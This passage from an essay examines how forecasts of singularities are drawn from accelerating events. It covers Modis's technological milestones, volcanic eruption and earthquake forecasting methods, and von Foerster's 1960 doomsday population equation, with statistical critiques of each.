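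Biologists have a closely related problem. Evolution seems to be much faster when measured over short periods than over long ones, in fossils, DNA and the formation of species. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, so a chart of rate against time has time on both axes. O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested how much of the pattern comes from this. They split each rate into its amount of change and its time span, then shuffled the amounts at random among the time spans to remove any real connection between the two, and calculated new rates from the mismatched pairs.

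The shuffled data looked nearly the same as the real data. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 rates of change in body size, the best model explained 86.9% of the variation. The same model fitted to shuffled data explained, on average, 85.6% of the variation in the real rates. The difference of 1.3 percentage points was statistically significant, so the real data contained something extra, but almost all of the apparent fit came from dividing by time and then plotting against time. Measurement error produces a hyperbola this way because an error of a given size becomes a larger rate when it is divided by a shorter time.

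Milestone forecasters can avoid this by plotting intervals against event number, which doesn't depend on the dates. If they prefer a log-log chart, they can generate random lists under the log-uniform null, analyse them exactly as they did the real list, and see how often the R-squared is at least as high.

The other feature is that the forecaster has often searched for the value of *T\** that gives the straightest line. The reported R-squared is then the highest among many dates tried, and *T\** should count as a fitted constant. Korotayev's R-squared barely changes as *T\** varies over sixty years, so this kind of search can select a date without providing much evidence for it over the others.

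*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* openly carries out such a search, and takes its date from the only one of its five series whose R-squared peaks at a finite date. With enough series, one will probably have such a peak by chance. The blogger later corrected three wrong scores in the series for a language model test, but the predicted date did not change because that series had never influenced it. Another series had only two data points, so a curve with two constants fitted it perfectly for every possible pole.

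### Would the forecast have worked before?

A rolling-origin test requires less theory. The forecaster picks a past event, fits the line using only the intervals completed by then, and compares the forecast with what followed. The forecaster then repeats this at the next event.

The 14 milestones that Modis published in 2026 are suitable for this test. The table gives a forecast from each milestone after the sixth, made by fitting a least-squares line to the logarithms of the intervals against event number. The ranges are approximate 95% ranges for the pole, assuming the line is the right model.

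| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Forecast wait for the next | Actual wait | Pole (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Domestication of fire | 700,000 | | 400,000 | |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | | 200,000 | |
| 3 | Earliest burial of the dead | 100,000 | | 60,000 | |
| 4 | Earliest rock art | 40,000 | | 29,930 | |
| 5 | First cities, agriculture | 10,070 | | 4,620 | |
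| 6 | Wheel, writing | 5,450 | | 2,914 | |
| 7 | Classical thought, democracy | 2,536 | 908 | 1,121 | 863 (20–3100) |
| 8 | Zero, decimals | 1,415 | 360 | 928 | 1147 (860–1750) |
| 9 | Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 208 | 287 | 1853 (1660–2320) |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 200 | 93 | 103 | 1955 (1875–2123) |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 97 | 39 | 46 | 1967 (1938–2023) |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 16 | 46 | 1977 (1965–1997) |
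| 13 | Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 9 | 28 | 2011 (2004–2025) |
| 14 | Artificial intelligence, social media | −23 | 5 | | 2033 (2028–2042) |

To see where these numbers come from, take the forecast from the industrial revolution, which Modis dates to 1800. Nine intervals are complete by then, from 400,000 years down to 287. The least-squares line through their base-10 logarithms is

log₁₀(interval) = 5.977 − 0.4008 × event number

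For event 10, this gives a logarithm of 1.97, or an interval of 93 years. Each step lowers the logarithm by 0.4008, so each interval is 10^(−0.4008), or 0.397, times the one before. The intervals from 1800 onward therefore add up to 93.3/(1 − 0.397), or 155 years, which puts the pole in 1955.

Each pole in the table is later than the one before, and the first seven have passed, the seventh in 2011, without an infinite rush of milestones. This resembles Kelly's complaint that the singularity is always near, except that here the pole comes from a fit that did not constrain its date. R-squared does not reveal the problem, since it is 0.98 for the fits ending at the 7th, 10th, 13th and 14th milestones.

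Some of this movement is noise. The early ranges are so wide that the forecast from the 7th milestone, in 863, is compatible with a true pole in the 2030s. Forecasts from even fewer intervals are useless. A fit ending at the 5th milestone puts the pole around AD 11,500, and one ending at the 6th puts it around 30 BC. The later forecasts are harder to attribute to noise. The ranges from the last three milestones don't overlap, and four of the seven ranges before the current one have expired, although 95% ranges should rarely miss if the line is the right model.

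All seven completed waits for the next milestone were longer than the line predicted. If the model were right, each wait would be about equally likely to be longer or shorter than predicted, and the chance of all seven being longer would be 1 in 128. Starting from the 4th milestone instead adds three forecasts, and nine of the ten waits were then longer than predicted. The chance of nine or more being longer would be about 1 in 93. The intervals have been shrinking, but by a smaller proportion over time. The fitted ratio rises from 0.35 at the 7th milestone to 0.43 at the 14th, and if it keeps rising toward 1, the pole may be much later or may not exist.

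Modis would take this as support for the logistic, but the logistic has a similar problem. The 2002 fit put the fastest change around 1990. The 2026 fit puts it at milestone 13.71, between the Internet in 1995 and AI in 2023, or around 2015 by linear interpolation. The peak therefore moved about 25 years later in the 24 years between the fits, although the two fits used different lists of milestones, so this isn't a strict rolling-origin test.

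The straight line puts the next milestone in about 2028, while Modis, using a logistic curve, expects it around 2050, in the form of a cluster of advances in fields such as bioengineering and quantum computing. Which prediction looks right will depend partly on who decides what counts as a milestone.

Hindsight is also the main weakness of the rolling-origin test, because Modis chose all 14 events with knowledge of everything up to 2026. A scholar in 537 BC, the date of the 7th milestone, would have made a different list, probably with more recent events and without the earliest burials. The test can still show that the line fails to describe Modis's own list, which would count against the method. Measuring how well the method forecasts requires records made before the outcome was known, and outcomes that don't depend on anyone's judgement of historical importance.

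## Trials on rock fracture, eruptions and earthquakes

Geologists also predict dates by extrapolating from accelerating events, and unlike compilers of milestone lists, they can check whether the date was right. Rock under a heavy load cracks faster and faster until it breaks. Small earthquakes often become more frequent before a volcano erupts, and some seismologists have looked for a similar build-up before large earthquakes. These forecasts work best for rock in a laboratory. Their record for volcanoes is mixed, and it is doubtful that the build-up before large earthquakes exists.

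### The failure forecast method

Researchers first used the failure forecast method on landslides, and the volcanologist Barry Voight applied it to eruptions in 1988. The forecaster measures the rate ρ of some warning signal, such as cracking sounds, small earthquakes or ground movement, and assumes that it follows Voight's relation:

dρ/d*t* = *K*ρ^*α*

*K* is a constant, and *α* controls how strongly the acceleration depends on the current rate. The rate grows exponentially and has no pole if *α* is 1, but any higher value produces a pole, which the forecaster takes as the time of failure. *Probabilistic Enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method Using a Stochastic Differential Equation* (2019) puts *α* between 1.7 and 2.3 for most volcanic data.

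An *α* of exactly 2 gives hyperbolic growth, and the inverse of the rate then falls in a straight line:

d(1/ρ)/d*t* = −(1/ρ²) × dρ/d*t* = −*K*

The inverse rate is the average interval between events. If a volcano has 10 earthquakes on day 0 and 20 on day 10, the average interval falls from 0.1 days to 0.05, and a straight line through the two points reaches zero on day 20. The line can reach zero because both axes are linear, which it couldn't do on a logarithmic scale.

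For other values of *α* above 1, the solution is

ρ = *k* / (*T\** − *t*)^*p*, with *p* = 1/(*α* − 1)

and the inverse rate follows a curve. A straight line that continues its current slope reaches zero after 1/*p* of the time actually left. With an *α* of 1.5, *p* is 2, so a forecaster who assumed a straight line would predict failure in half the true time. Someone who knows *p* can straighten the curve by plotting ρ^(−1/*p*) instead.

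At Mount St Helens, the forecast eruption date depended heavily on the exponent *α*. *Probabilistic Enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method Using a Stochastic Differential Equation* reanalysed the movement of a fault there in the summer of 1981. With an *α* of about 1.6, which Voight had calculated using the known eruption date, the average forecast was one day early. Estimating *α* without that date gave 1.3. The forecasts were then 11 to 14 days late, and the actual date fell outside their uncertainty ranges.

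The method has a physical basis. Cracks grow and join up, which weakens the material and makes further cracking easier. But the relation assumes constant stress and temperature. Experimenters can hold the load constant in a test, but not inside a volcano. *Acoustic Emission Cascade Predicting Progression to Failure of Rock and Bone* (2025) points out that if the load changes during a test, the rate of cracking reflects the changing load as well as the material's approach to failure.

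### Why least squares gave early dates

For two decades, researchers usually fitted the line by least squares, and nobody formally tested how good the forecasts were. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, tested them on simulated records that followed Voight's relation exactly, apart from random noise, with failure on day 1,000. They first used 200 records of strain, the amount by which a material has deformed. Throughout the last third of the period, least squares predicted too early a date for all 200. The predicted date was still too early when the data ran right up to the failure.

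Taking the inverse of the event rate distorts the errors. Suppose a volcano averages four earthquakes a day, so the correct inverse rate is 0.25. Days with two and six earthquakes are equally far from the average, but their inverse rates are 0.50 and 0.17, so the error is three times as large on the quieter day. Random scatter therefore raises the inverse rates overall, especially early in the record, when events are few. As a result, the fitted line starts too high, falls too steeply and reaches zero too soon.

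A generalized linear model avoids this by fitting the curve to the rates themselves. The forecaster specifies the curve, here ρ = (*a* + *bt*)^(−*p*), and the type of scatter expected around it, which is Poisson for earthquake counts. The program finds the *a* and *b* that make the data most likely, and the pole is at −*a*/*b*. Bell and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 simulated sequences of strain and of earthquakes, with forecasts made on days 750, 850 and 950. The least-squares forecasts were too early on average and widely scattered. The generalized linear model had an average error close to zero and much less scatter, although its forecasts were less precise from earthquakes than from strain.

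Bell and colleagues then used data from creep tests on real rock. In a creep test, the experimenter holds a sample under a constant load somewhat below its breaking strength until it fails. One sample of Darley Dale sandstone lasted about two and a half days. They used the strain from one test and the acoustic emissions (the tiny sounds of cracking) from another, and updated the forecast through the final third of each. The generalized linear model came closer to the true failure time in both tests and was steadier. The forecasts still relied on hindsight, because they took *p* from earlier analysis of the complete records.

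The September 1989 eruption of Etna was harder to predict. Earthquakes became more frequent beforehand, but both methods predicted the eruption too early. The generalized linear model came much closer than least squares, which routinely gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made. A volcanologist using least squares would have known that the forecast was wrong, but not when to expect the eruption.

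A better method of fitting also can't help if the curve is wrong. Bell and colleagues, who compared exponential and power-law curves on simulated data in 2011, fitted both to real sequences in the same paper. Only the power law, which has a pole, fitted the sandstone, and it also fitted Etna much better than the exponential did. But the exponential was hundreds of times as likely as the power law for one intrusion of magma at Kilauea in Hawaii, and about a thousand times as likely for another. It also fitted the earthquakes before Mauna Loa's 1984 eruption better. Neither curve fitted the five-year build-up to Kilauea's 1983 eruption.

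The Hawaiian sequences may still have had a pole. Magma may reach the surface well before the cracking rate would become infinite, and a power law that stops early looks like an exponential. Even then, a forecaster could not use the pole as the date of the eruption.

### Forecasts made in real time

Forecasting from a partial record is harder than fitting a curve to a complete one. *Performance of the 'material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations* (Boué, Lesage and colleagues, 2016) tested an automatic version of the method on 13 years of recordings from Colima in Mexico, 10 years from Piton de la Fournaise on Réunion and several months from Merapi in Java. The recordings included the lead-up to 64 eruptions, and about 62% of these sequences were suitable for the method. It successfully forecast half of the eruptions in hindsight, but only 36% when it had just the data available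 at the time.

Real-time forecasts were much more reliable when they met two reliability criteria, succeeding in 83% of those cases. *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method*, an earlier paper on the same approach, judges a forecast by how narrow its range of dates is and whether the date stays stable as new data arrive. The poles fitted to Modis's 14 milestones would have failed the second check because they moved later with every new milestone.

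The 64 sequences all ended in eruptions, so these percentages don't measure how often the method would raise an alarm for unrest that dies down. Simulations in *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* suggest that false alarms are unavoidable, even for a volcano that follows the law perfectly.

Eruptions can also be forecast without assuming that the acceleration leads to a singularity. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, studied alarms based only on the number of earthquakes a day at Piton de la Fournaise. The best version averaged the count over five days and kept each alarm on for five days. Its alarms covered less than 20% of the time and caught 65% of the eruptions, whereas alarms at random times would have caught less than about 20%. The count was useful despite many false alarms.

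The latest test, at Axial Seamount, is still running. This submarine volcano, about 500 km off Oregon, erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Researchers used the rise of the seafloor to forecast the 2015 eruption about seven months ahead, to within a one-year window. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) reports that later forecasts by the same technique were unreliable because the seafloor did not rise at a steady rate. In January 2026, Newsbeast reported that the expected date had moved from 2025 to the middle or end of 2026 (*Το γιγαντιαίο υποθαλάσσιο ηφαίστειο που είναι ενεργό και αναμένεται να εκραγεί*, "The giant submarine volcano that is active and expected to erupt").

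Lei and colleagues are trying a different model there:

Ω(*t*) = *A* + [*B* + *C* cos(*ω* ln(*T\** − *t*) − *φ*)] × (*T\** − *t*)^*m*

Ω is the total uplift or a running total based on earthquake energy, and the cosine adds bursts and lulls to a smooth acceleration. The cosine completes a cycle whenever the time left shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/*ω*), so each interval between bursts is e^(−2π/*ω*) times the one before. Nottale, Chaline and Grou fitted this log-periodic pattern to economic crises. Landslides can look similar, and Lei and Sornette's study of 52 landslide crises, *Log‐Periodic Power Law Singularities in Landslide Dynamics* (2025), describes sudden bursts of movement separated by ever shorter quiet spells.

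Hindsight is a serious concern because the model is so flexible. It has seven constants, and the range of *ω* allowed at Axial corresponds to any interval ratio from 0.08 to 0.78. Until this experiment, researchers had applied it to volcanoes only in retrospect. Since November 2025, the team has therefore sealed a forecast roughly once a month by publishing its digital fingerprint, which will reveal any later change to the document. The team promises to release all the forecasts, right or wrong, after the next eruption. By 8 November 2026 it had sealed twelve, and the volcano had not erupted.

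This is a much fairer test than a fit to past eruptions, but the team plans to work out the statistical criteria for success only after it opens the forecasts, which leaves some room for judgement. All twelve forecasts also concern the same eruption, so they are far from independent.

### Accelerating moment release

Forecasting a large earthquake would be far more valuable, and in the 1990s there seemed to be a way to do it. A large earthquake relieves stress in the surrounding region, which then has fewer earthquakes. As plate movement restores the stress, moderate earthquakes should return and become more frequent or larger until the next large one. Seismologists call this pattern accelerating moment release, after "moment", a measure of an earthquake's size.

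Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a testable procedure in 1998. They took the earthquakes within some distance of a large one, over some number of years beforehand, and added up the square roots of their energies. An earthquake one magnitude larger adds about 5.6 times as much to this total. They then fitted the total with a straight line, which means a steady release, and with an accelerating curve that ends at the large earthquake:

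total = *A* + *B*(*T\** − *t*)^*m*

The score is the ratio of the two typical errors:

*C* = error of the accelerating curve / error of the straight line

A *C* below 1 favours acceleration, and Bowman and colleagues counted 0.7 or less as a detection. All eight California earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more in their study met this criterion.

In this procedure, *T\** is the known date of the large earthquake, so the fit shows only whether the earlier earthquakes seem to speed up and doesn't predict when anything will happen. The result also depends on which earlier earthquakes the researcher includes. Bowman and colleagues adjusted the search radius for each large earthquake to get the lowest *C*, and apparently chose the starting date the same way.

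Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008), in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, made this search systematic by trying every radius from 20 to 1,000 km in 20 km steps and every starting year in the catalogue. For a 1990 earthquake and a catalogue that begins in 1950, this gives 2,000 combinations, from which the researcher keeps the best.

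To test the search method, they also looked for deceleration and found it before each of the same eight earthquakes, with a *C* below 0.7. The radii and periods were similar to those for acceleration, so the two patterns did not belong to different scales.

The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 followed a quiet spell from 1956 to 1968. A record starting in 1967, near the end of that spell, shows acceleration, while one starting in 1950 shows deceleration. Before the Sumatra earthquake of 2004, both patterns depended largely on two magnitude 7.9 earthquakes in June 2000, which look like a final burst in a record starting around 1980 and an initial burst in one starting around 2000.

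The area and period that best showed acceleration also differed between studies. For the 1994 Northridge earthquake, Bowman and colleagues had chosen a radius of 73 km and a period of 2 years, while Hardebeck and colleagues, searching for the same pattern, chose 380 km and 38 years. Evidence of a gradual build-up of stress over a whole region shouldn't depend so heavily on the area the researcher chooses.

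The obvious remedy is to fix the window in advance. Bowman and colleagues had reported that acceleration covered a larger region before larger earthquakes, which suggested a rule for choosing the radius. When Hardebeck and colleagues applied this rule, together with a similar one for the starting date, none of the eight earthquakes passed. The relationship between magnitude and region size seems to have been an artifact of the method. For each large earthquake, Bowman and colleagues had generally counted only earthquakes up to two magnitudes smaller. Larger earthquakes are rarer, so the search before a very large one had to cover a larger area to find enough of them. When the minimum was fixed at magnitude 4, the relationship disappeared.

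### Synthetic catalogues

The search could still have found a real signal along with the false ones. To check, Hardebeck and colleagues made four kinds of synthetic catalogue, which are simulated earthquake records with no built-in acceleration, and analysed them in the same way as the real record. They then compared the *C* values from these catalogues with those for 42 real earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in California and Nevada.

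| Synthetic catalogue | Clusters in space | Clusters in time | Significantly more acceleration in the real record? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random places and times | No | No | Yes |
| Real places, random times | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simulated aftershocks, magnitudes from a standard formula | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulated aftershocks, magnitudes from the real record | Yes | Yes | No |

A researcher who had used only the first two catalogues would have accepted the hypothesis. Real earthquakes trigger others, and the last two catalogues include this effect. More earthquakes happen during a burst of activity, so a large one is more likely then. A large earthquake will therefore often follow shortly after a burst, even though nothing was building up over the years. The burst does carry some information about the risk, but ordinary aftershock statistics already use it, and more directly.

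The choice of baseline matters just as much for milestones. It is easy to show that they don't occur at a constant rate, but they can look unremarkable compared with events scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Bowman and colleagues had also simulated random records, but they left out clustering and did not tune the starting date as they had for the real earthquakes. A random record gave a *C* below 0.7 half the time, so they calculated the chance of eight such results in a row as 0.5⁸, or about 1 in 256. This assumes the eight results were independent, but they came from one catalogue, where a single cluster can lower *C* for several large earthquakes at once.

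Robinson, Zhou and colleagues (2005), in *Precursory accelerating seismic moment release (AMR) in a synthetic seismicity catalog*, looked for acceleration in a computer model of 256 faults that pass stress to one another. The model should show acceleration if rising stress alone causes it. An accelerating curve fitted significantly better than a straight line before only 5 of the 18 largest earthquakes, and even then only weakly. At least as high a proportion of earthquakes passed this test in 8% of 1,000 randomized catalogues. Robinson and colleagues concluded that acceleration is unlikely to be a common warning sign, unless the model lacks something that causes it in the real Earth.

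Case studies can be misleading even when each is statistically sound. Hardebeck and colleagues cite earlier work by Reasenberg and Matthews on 32 earthquakes in California and Japan. Activity increased significantly before four of them, decreased significantly before three, and did not change significantly before the other 25. Each of the seven significant changes could have been reported in its own paper as a warning sign, but the 32 earthquakes together show no consistent pattern.

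### Acceleration from better detection, totals and stacking

Better instruments can also create an apparent trend. Bowman and colleagues used records going back to 1910 for two of their earthquakes, although routine measurement of magnitudes in northern California began only in 1948. To compensate, they counted only earthquakes of at least magnitude 5.5 from the early period, but the statewide record was incomplete even at magnitude 6. As detection improved, the number of recorded earthquakes would have risen even if the real number had not.

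Earthquakes at Kilauea also appeared to increase before eruptions when they had not. In *Earthquakes are not enough warning for some volcanic eruptions* (2013), the volcanologist Andrew Bell explains that newer equipment picked up many more small earthquakes and that earlier studies had counted some data twice.

A running total causes a separate problem, because each value contains all the earlier ones. If the total drifts upward for a while, it stays high, and a smooth curve will fit it well. Greenhough, Bell and Main (2009), in *Comment on "Relationship between accelerating seismicity and quiescence"*, show this with 1,000 random steps whose average size never changes. They fitted straight lines to two arbitrary stretches of the running total and got R-squared values of 0.84 and 0.92. The errors around such a line are also strongly correlated, so the usual significance tests don't apply.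 This also weakens *C*, because it compares two fits to a running total. Greenhough and colleagues recommend testing the individual events or steps instead, after allowing for clustering.

A 2015 dispute concerned a third way to create acceleration. Seismologists often record only a few small earthquakes before each large one, so they use stacking, which means lining up many records by the time of the large earthquake and adding them together. In 2013 a team led by Michel Bouchon reported that stacked records showed significant acceleration before large earthquakes at plate boundaries, but not before those inside plates. The team took this as a sign that large earthquakes have a preparatory phase.

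Felzer, Page and Michael (2015), in *Artificial seismic acceleration*, agreed that the plate-boundary earthquakes had more foreshocks, but not that the foreshocks predicted large earthquakes in particular. Any earthquake can trigger others. Occasionally a triggered earthquake is larger than the first, which only then is called a foreshock. Triggered earthquakes are most likely soon after the first, and the chance of one falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed.

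If a hundred earthquake records contain one foreshock each, no single record can show acceleration. But if many of the foreshocks came an hour or a day before the large earthquake and few came a month before, the stacked records form a smooth curve that rises toward a pole at the time of the large earthquake. Nobody could have seen that curve during any of the sequences, because its times are measured back from an earthquake that had not yet happened.

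Stacking has caused a similar argument about ground movement. Bletery and Nocquet reported in 2023 that stacked GPS records showed faults slipping faster and faster before earthquakes of at least magnitude 7. In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, they defend the result but confirm that the signal vanishes after a correction for noise shared by the GPS stations.

### The case for the defence

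Defenders of accelerating moment release argue that Hardebeck and colleagues left out the small earthquakes needed to detect it. *Testing the accelerating moment release (AMR) hypothesis in areas of high stress* (Guilhem, Bürgmann and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the seismologist Arnaud Mignan's case. Mignan found that the signal before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake in Italy became significant only when he included earthquakes below magnitude 3.4, whereas Hardebeck and colleagues had used only those of at least magnitude 4. He also argues that acceleration need not precede every large earthquake, because local variations in stress can hide it, and that *C* is a poor tool for finding the right area and period.

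The point about small earthquakes is reasonable. Hardebeck and colleagues left them out because the older California record is incomplete, so their test can't rule out a signal that appears only in small earthquakes. But a forecaster who uses that signal has to rely on the few recent decades with good records, which contain few large earthquakes. And if acceleration comes before only some large earthquakes, someone has to say in advance which ones, because otherwise any failed forecast can be called an exception.

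Other changes to the method haven't made it work so far. Hardebeck and colleagues found that searching only the areas where stress should have been rising, instead of a circle, improved *C* for three earthquakes out of nine and made it worse for five. Removing aftershocks didn't help, and neither did holding the exponent at 0.3, the value that theory and earlier studies supported.

Guilhem and colleagues then searched without starting from a known earthquake, as a forecaster would have to. They kept the magnitude range, radius and period fixed, and calculated *C* across southern California at various dates between 1955 and 2005. They compared the results with the large earthquakes that occurred and with maps of how stress had built up since 1812. They found no convincing match between accelerating activity and high stress, and concluded that the method has little practical use for assessing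 earthquake hazard in the region.

The idea of a short preparatory phase, lasting days or months, is more promising than one lasting decades. Guilhem and colleagues mention slow slip on the fault as a possible cause of some foreshock sequences, a different mechanism from a regional build-up of stress. The evidence that Felzer and colleagues criticized can't establish whether such a phase exists, because ordinary triggering would produce the same stacked curve.

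### Why the sandstone forecasts worked better

In a creep test, the load is constant, and the researcher knows that cracking accelerates because cracks make further cracking easier. Theory also predicts the kind of curve to expect. The grains are small compared with the sample, so no single crack matters much and the rock as a whole can follow a smooth curve. Bell and colleagues contrast this with volcanoes, where the failure of one large obstruction or a small intrusion of magma can disturb the whole record. In *Heterogeneity*, Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues tested artificial samples containing different amounts of gas and found that the accuracy of forecasts depended on how uneven the material was, so a forecaster needs to know something about the object as well as its events.

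A creep test also produces many more events than a milestone list contains, so different curves are easier to tell apart. Researchers can break one sample after another in the laboratory and learn the exponent from earlier samples before forecasting the next. *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* (2026) links the time of failure to primary creep, the early phase of deformation, both in the laboratory and in natural systems.

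The time when the sandstone broke is clear, the time of an eruption is nearly as clear, and the time of a large earthquake is known to the second, so researchers can easily tell when a forecast was wrong. Geologists could therefore discover that least squares gave dates that were too early and that a promising warning sign was largely a product of the search. They could also establish, within about ten years of Bowman's paper, that large earthquakes were still not predictable.

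## Dated predictions that have come due

One forecast drawn from accelerating history had an outcome that was easy to check. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that the number of people on Earth would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday equation

The simplest equation for population growth is

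d*N*/d*t* = *aN*

where *N* is the number of people and *a* is births minus deaths per person per year. If *a* is constant, growth is exponential. Demographers often let *a* fall as *N* rises, because crowded populations compete for food and space. This produces an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that people are different, because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hazards. They therefore let *a* rise with population:

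*a* = *a₀N*^(1/*k*), which leads to *N* = *K* / (*T\** − *t*)^*k*

When *k* is 1, twice as many people means twice the growth rate per person, and the curve is a hyperbola with a pole at *T\**. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed to copy another. Least squares gave

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years on the pole and 0.009 on the exponent. The typical error was about 7%.

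On this curve, each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left before the pole, so each interval between doublings is about half as long as the one before. The equation therefore makes the same kind of prediction as a milestone list, except that nobody has to decide what counts as a doubling.

The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster didn't mean the infinity literally either. He used the equation to get attention for population control, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). His paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding population at a chosen level, and estimates that this would mean halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family.

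The subtitle is also conditional. Population will approach infinity at this date *if* it grows as it has for two millennia, so strictly, a change in growth can't refute the forecast. But the paper also concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, which was largely right about food. It argues that the forecast is fairly safe because it extends the data by only 4%, but that figure counts calendar years, and over those years the forecast population rises from three billion to infinity.

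### The critics, and thirty good years

The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote in *Science* in 1962 that no forecast would be shown to be unreliable faster. Demographers also objected that population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The curve's doubling time did not fall that low until the spring of 2025, so this objection rules out only the last year and a half of the curve. A stronger objection is that a woman can have only so many children. This limits the growth rate, so population can't grow faster than exponentially and can't become infinite at a finite date.

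The critics were right that there would be no pole, but Dorn was wrong about how soon the curve would fail. Letters to *Science* in 1975 and 1987 found that population had matched or exceeded the equation's predictions. EIKE's *Es ist soweit! Laut Science Magazine* (2026) ("The Time Has Come! According to *Science* Magazine"), an article from a German advocacy group, reports from the second letter, by Stuart Umpleby, that the equation predicted 3.969 billion people for 1980 and the actual population was 4.414 billion. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections.

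| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Population relative to the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.41 | 11% ahead |
| 1993 | 5.5 | about 5.5 | Level |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.9 | About 5% behind |
| Mid-2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 89% behind |
| November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 | |

Population fell below the curve around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in The Week. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still above the curve in 1994. These accounts are compatible because population and the curve were nearly equal then, so a small revision to the estimates could move the crossing by a year. Willms found that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

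The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of 5.5 years. If the pole were in 2032 and the rest of the equation stayed the same, the predicted population would already be about 33 billion.

### Growth turned long before the total did

The growth rate showed that the prediction was failing much earlier than the total population did. EIKE puts the peak growth rate at about 2.3% a year in 1963, three years after the paper came out. The curve required only about 1.6% that year, so population was rising faster than predicted. The growth rate then fell, while the curve required it to keep rising. Population had risen above the curve, but between 1980 and 1993 it grew about 1.7% a year while the curve required about 2.5%, which eliminated that excess. By 2023 actual growth was about 0.9%, and the curve required 29%.

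The model's central assumption, that more people means faster growth per person, stopped holding in the 1960s, but the total population stayed on or above the curve for another thirty years. The checks of 1975 and 1987 compared totals, but comparing growth rates over time would have revealed the problem sooner. Similarly, the newest interval in a list of milestones can reveal a slowdown that barely affects a fit to the whole list.

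Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen on von Foerster: "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Nobody knew in 1960 that population growth was so close to its peak, and the 24 estimates could not have shown it.

The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is roughly the cut that Von Foerster and colleagues called for, though it happened without the "peoplo-stat" they proposed. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have more children. Population is still growing, partly because people live longer.

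*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation to a model in which growth per person rises exponentially with population. The approximation holds only while population has a small effect on growth, so it is unreliable near the pole. This doesn't explain why real growth slowed, because the full equation grows even faster than the approximation and has an earlier pole. Growth slowed because people had fewer children, which neither equation includes.

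### A refit with data to 2023

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and got a pole in 2030, close to the original. He doesn't expect an infinity, and adds a cutoff that turns the pole into a peak. Leaving out a small correction for early dates, his formula is

*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, the 32 has little effect and the curve is a hyperbola. Within a few decades of 2030, the 32 dominates, so population levels off, peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030 before declining.

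He says that population departed from the hyperbola after 2000, but his numbers suggest that it did so earlier. Without the cutoff, his curve gives 5.0 billion people in 1980 (14% too many) and 7.7 billion in 1997 (about 30% too many). The pole in 2030 therefore depends on the cutoff as well as the hyperbola, so it isn't really an independent confirmation of 2026.

Other curves suggest that the date is even less certain. Yakovenko describes earlier work by Johansen and Sornette, who tried poles in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found that the best exponent changed with the pole, from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a pole around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. The original margin of 5.5 years was too narrow because it was calculated as if the form of the curve were known.

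The refit also casts doubt on the 1960 paper's claim that the predicted date had been stable for centuries. According to that paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. (These figures are margins of error around 2026, though Bellina and colleagues report them as the years left before the singularity.) Yakovenko finds that the data up to 1700 fit a slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130. Growth roughly quadrupled in speed around 1693, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. On these data, someone fitting the curve in 1690 would have missed 2026 by about eleven centuries. The disagreement may come partly from the data, because estimates of early populations are rough and the two papers used different ones.

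World population has probably already passed the maximum of 8.23 billion that Yakovenko predicted. He gives a population of 8.062 billion in 2023, and growth of 0.9% a year since then would have taken it past his maximum around the end of 2025. Popular Science puts it at about 8.3 billion in 2026. A small excess isn't decisive yet, because he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly below the United Nations'. But the United Nations expects growth to continue until the 2080s, to about 10.3 billion, so the two forecasts will be far apart within a few years.

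### Modis's missing milestones

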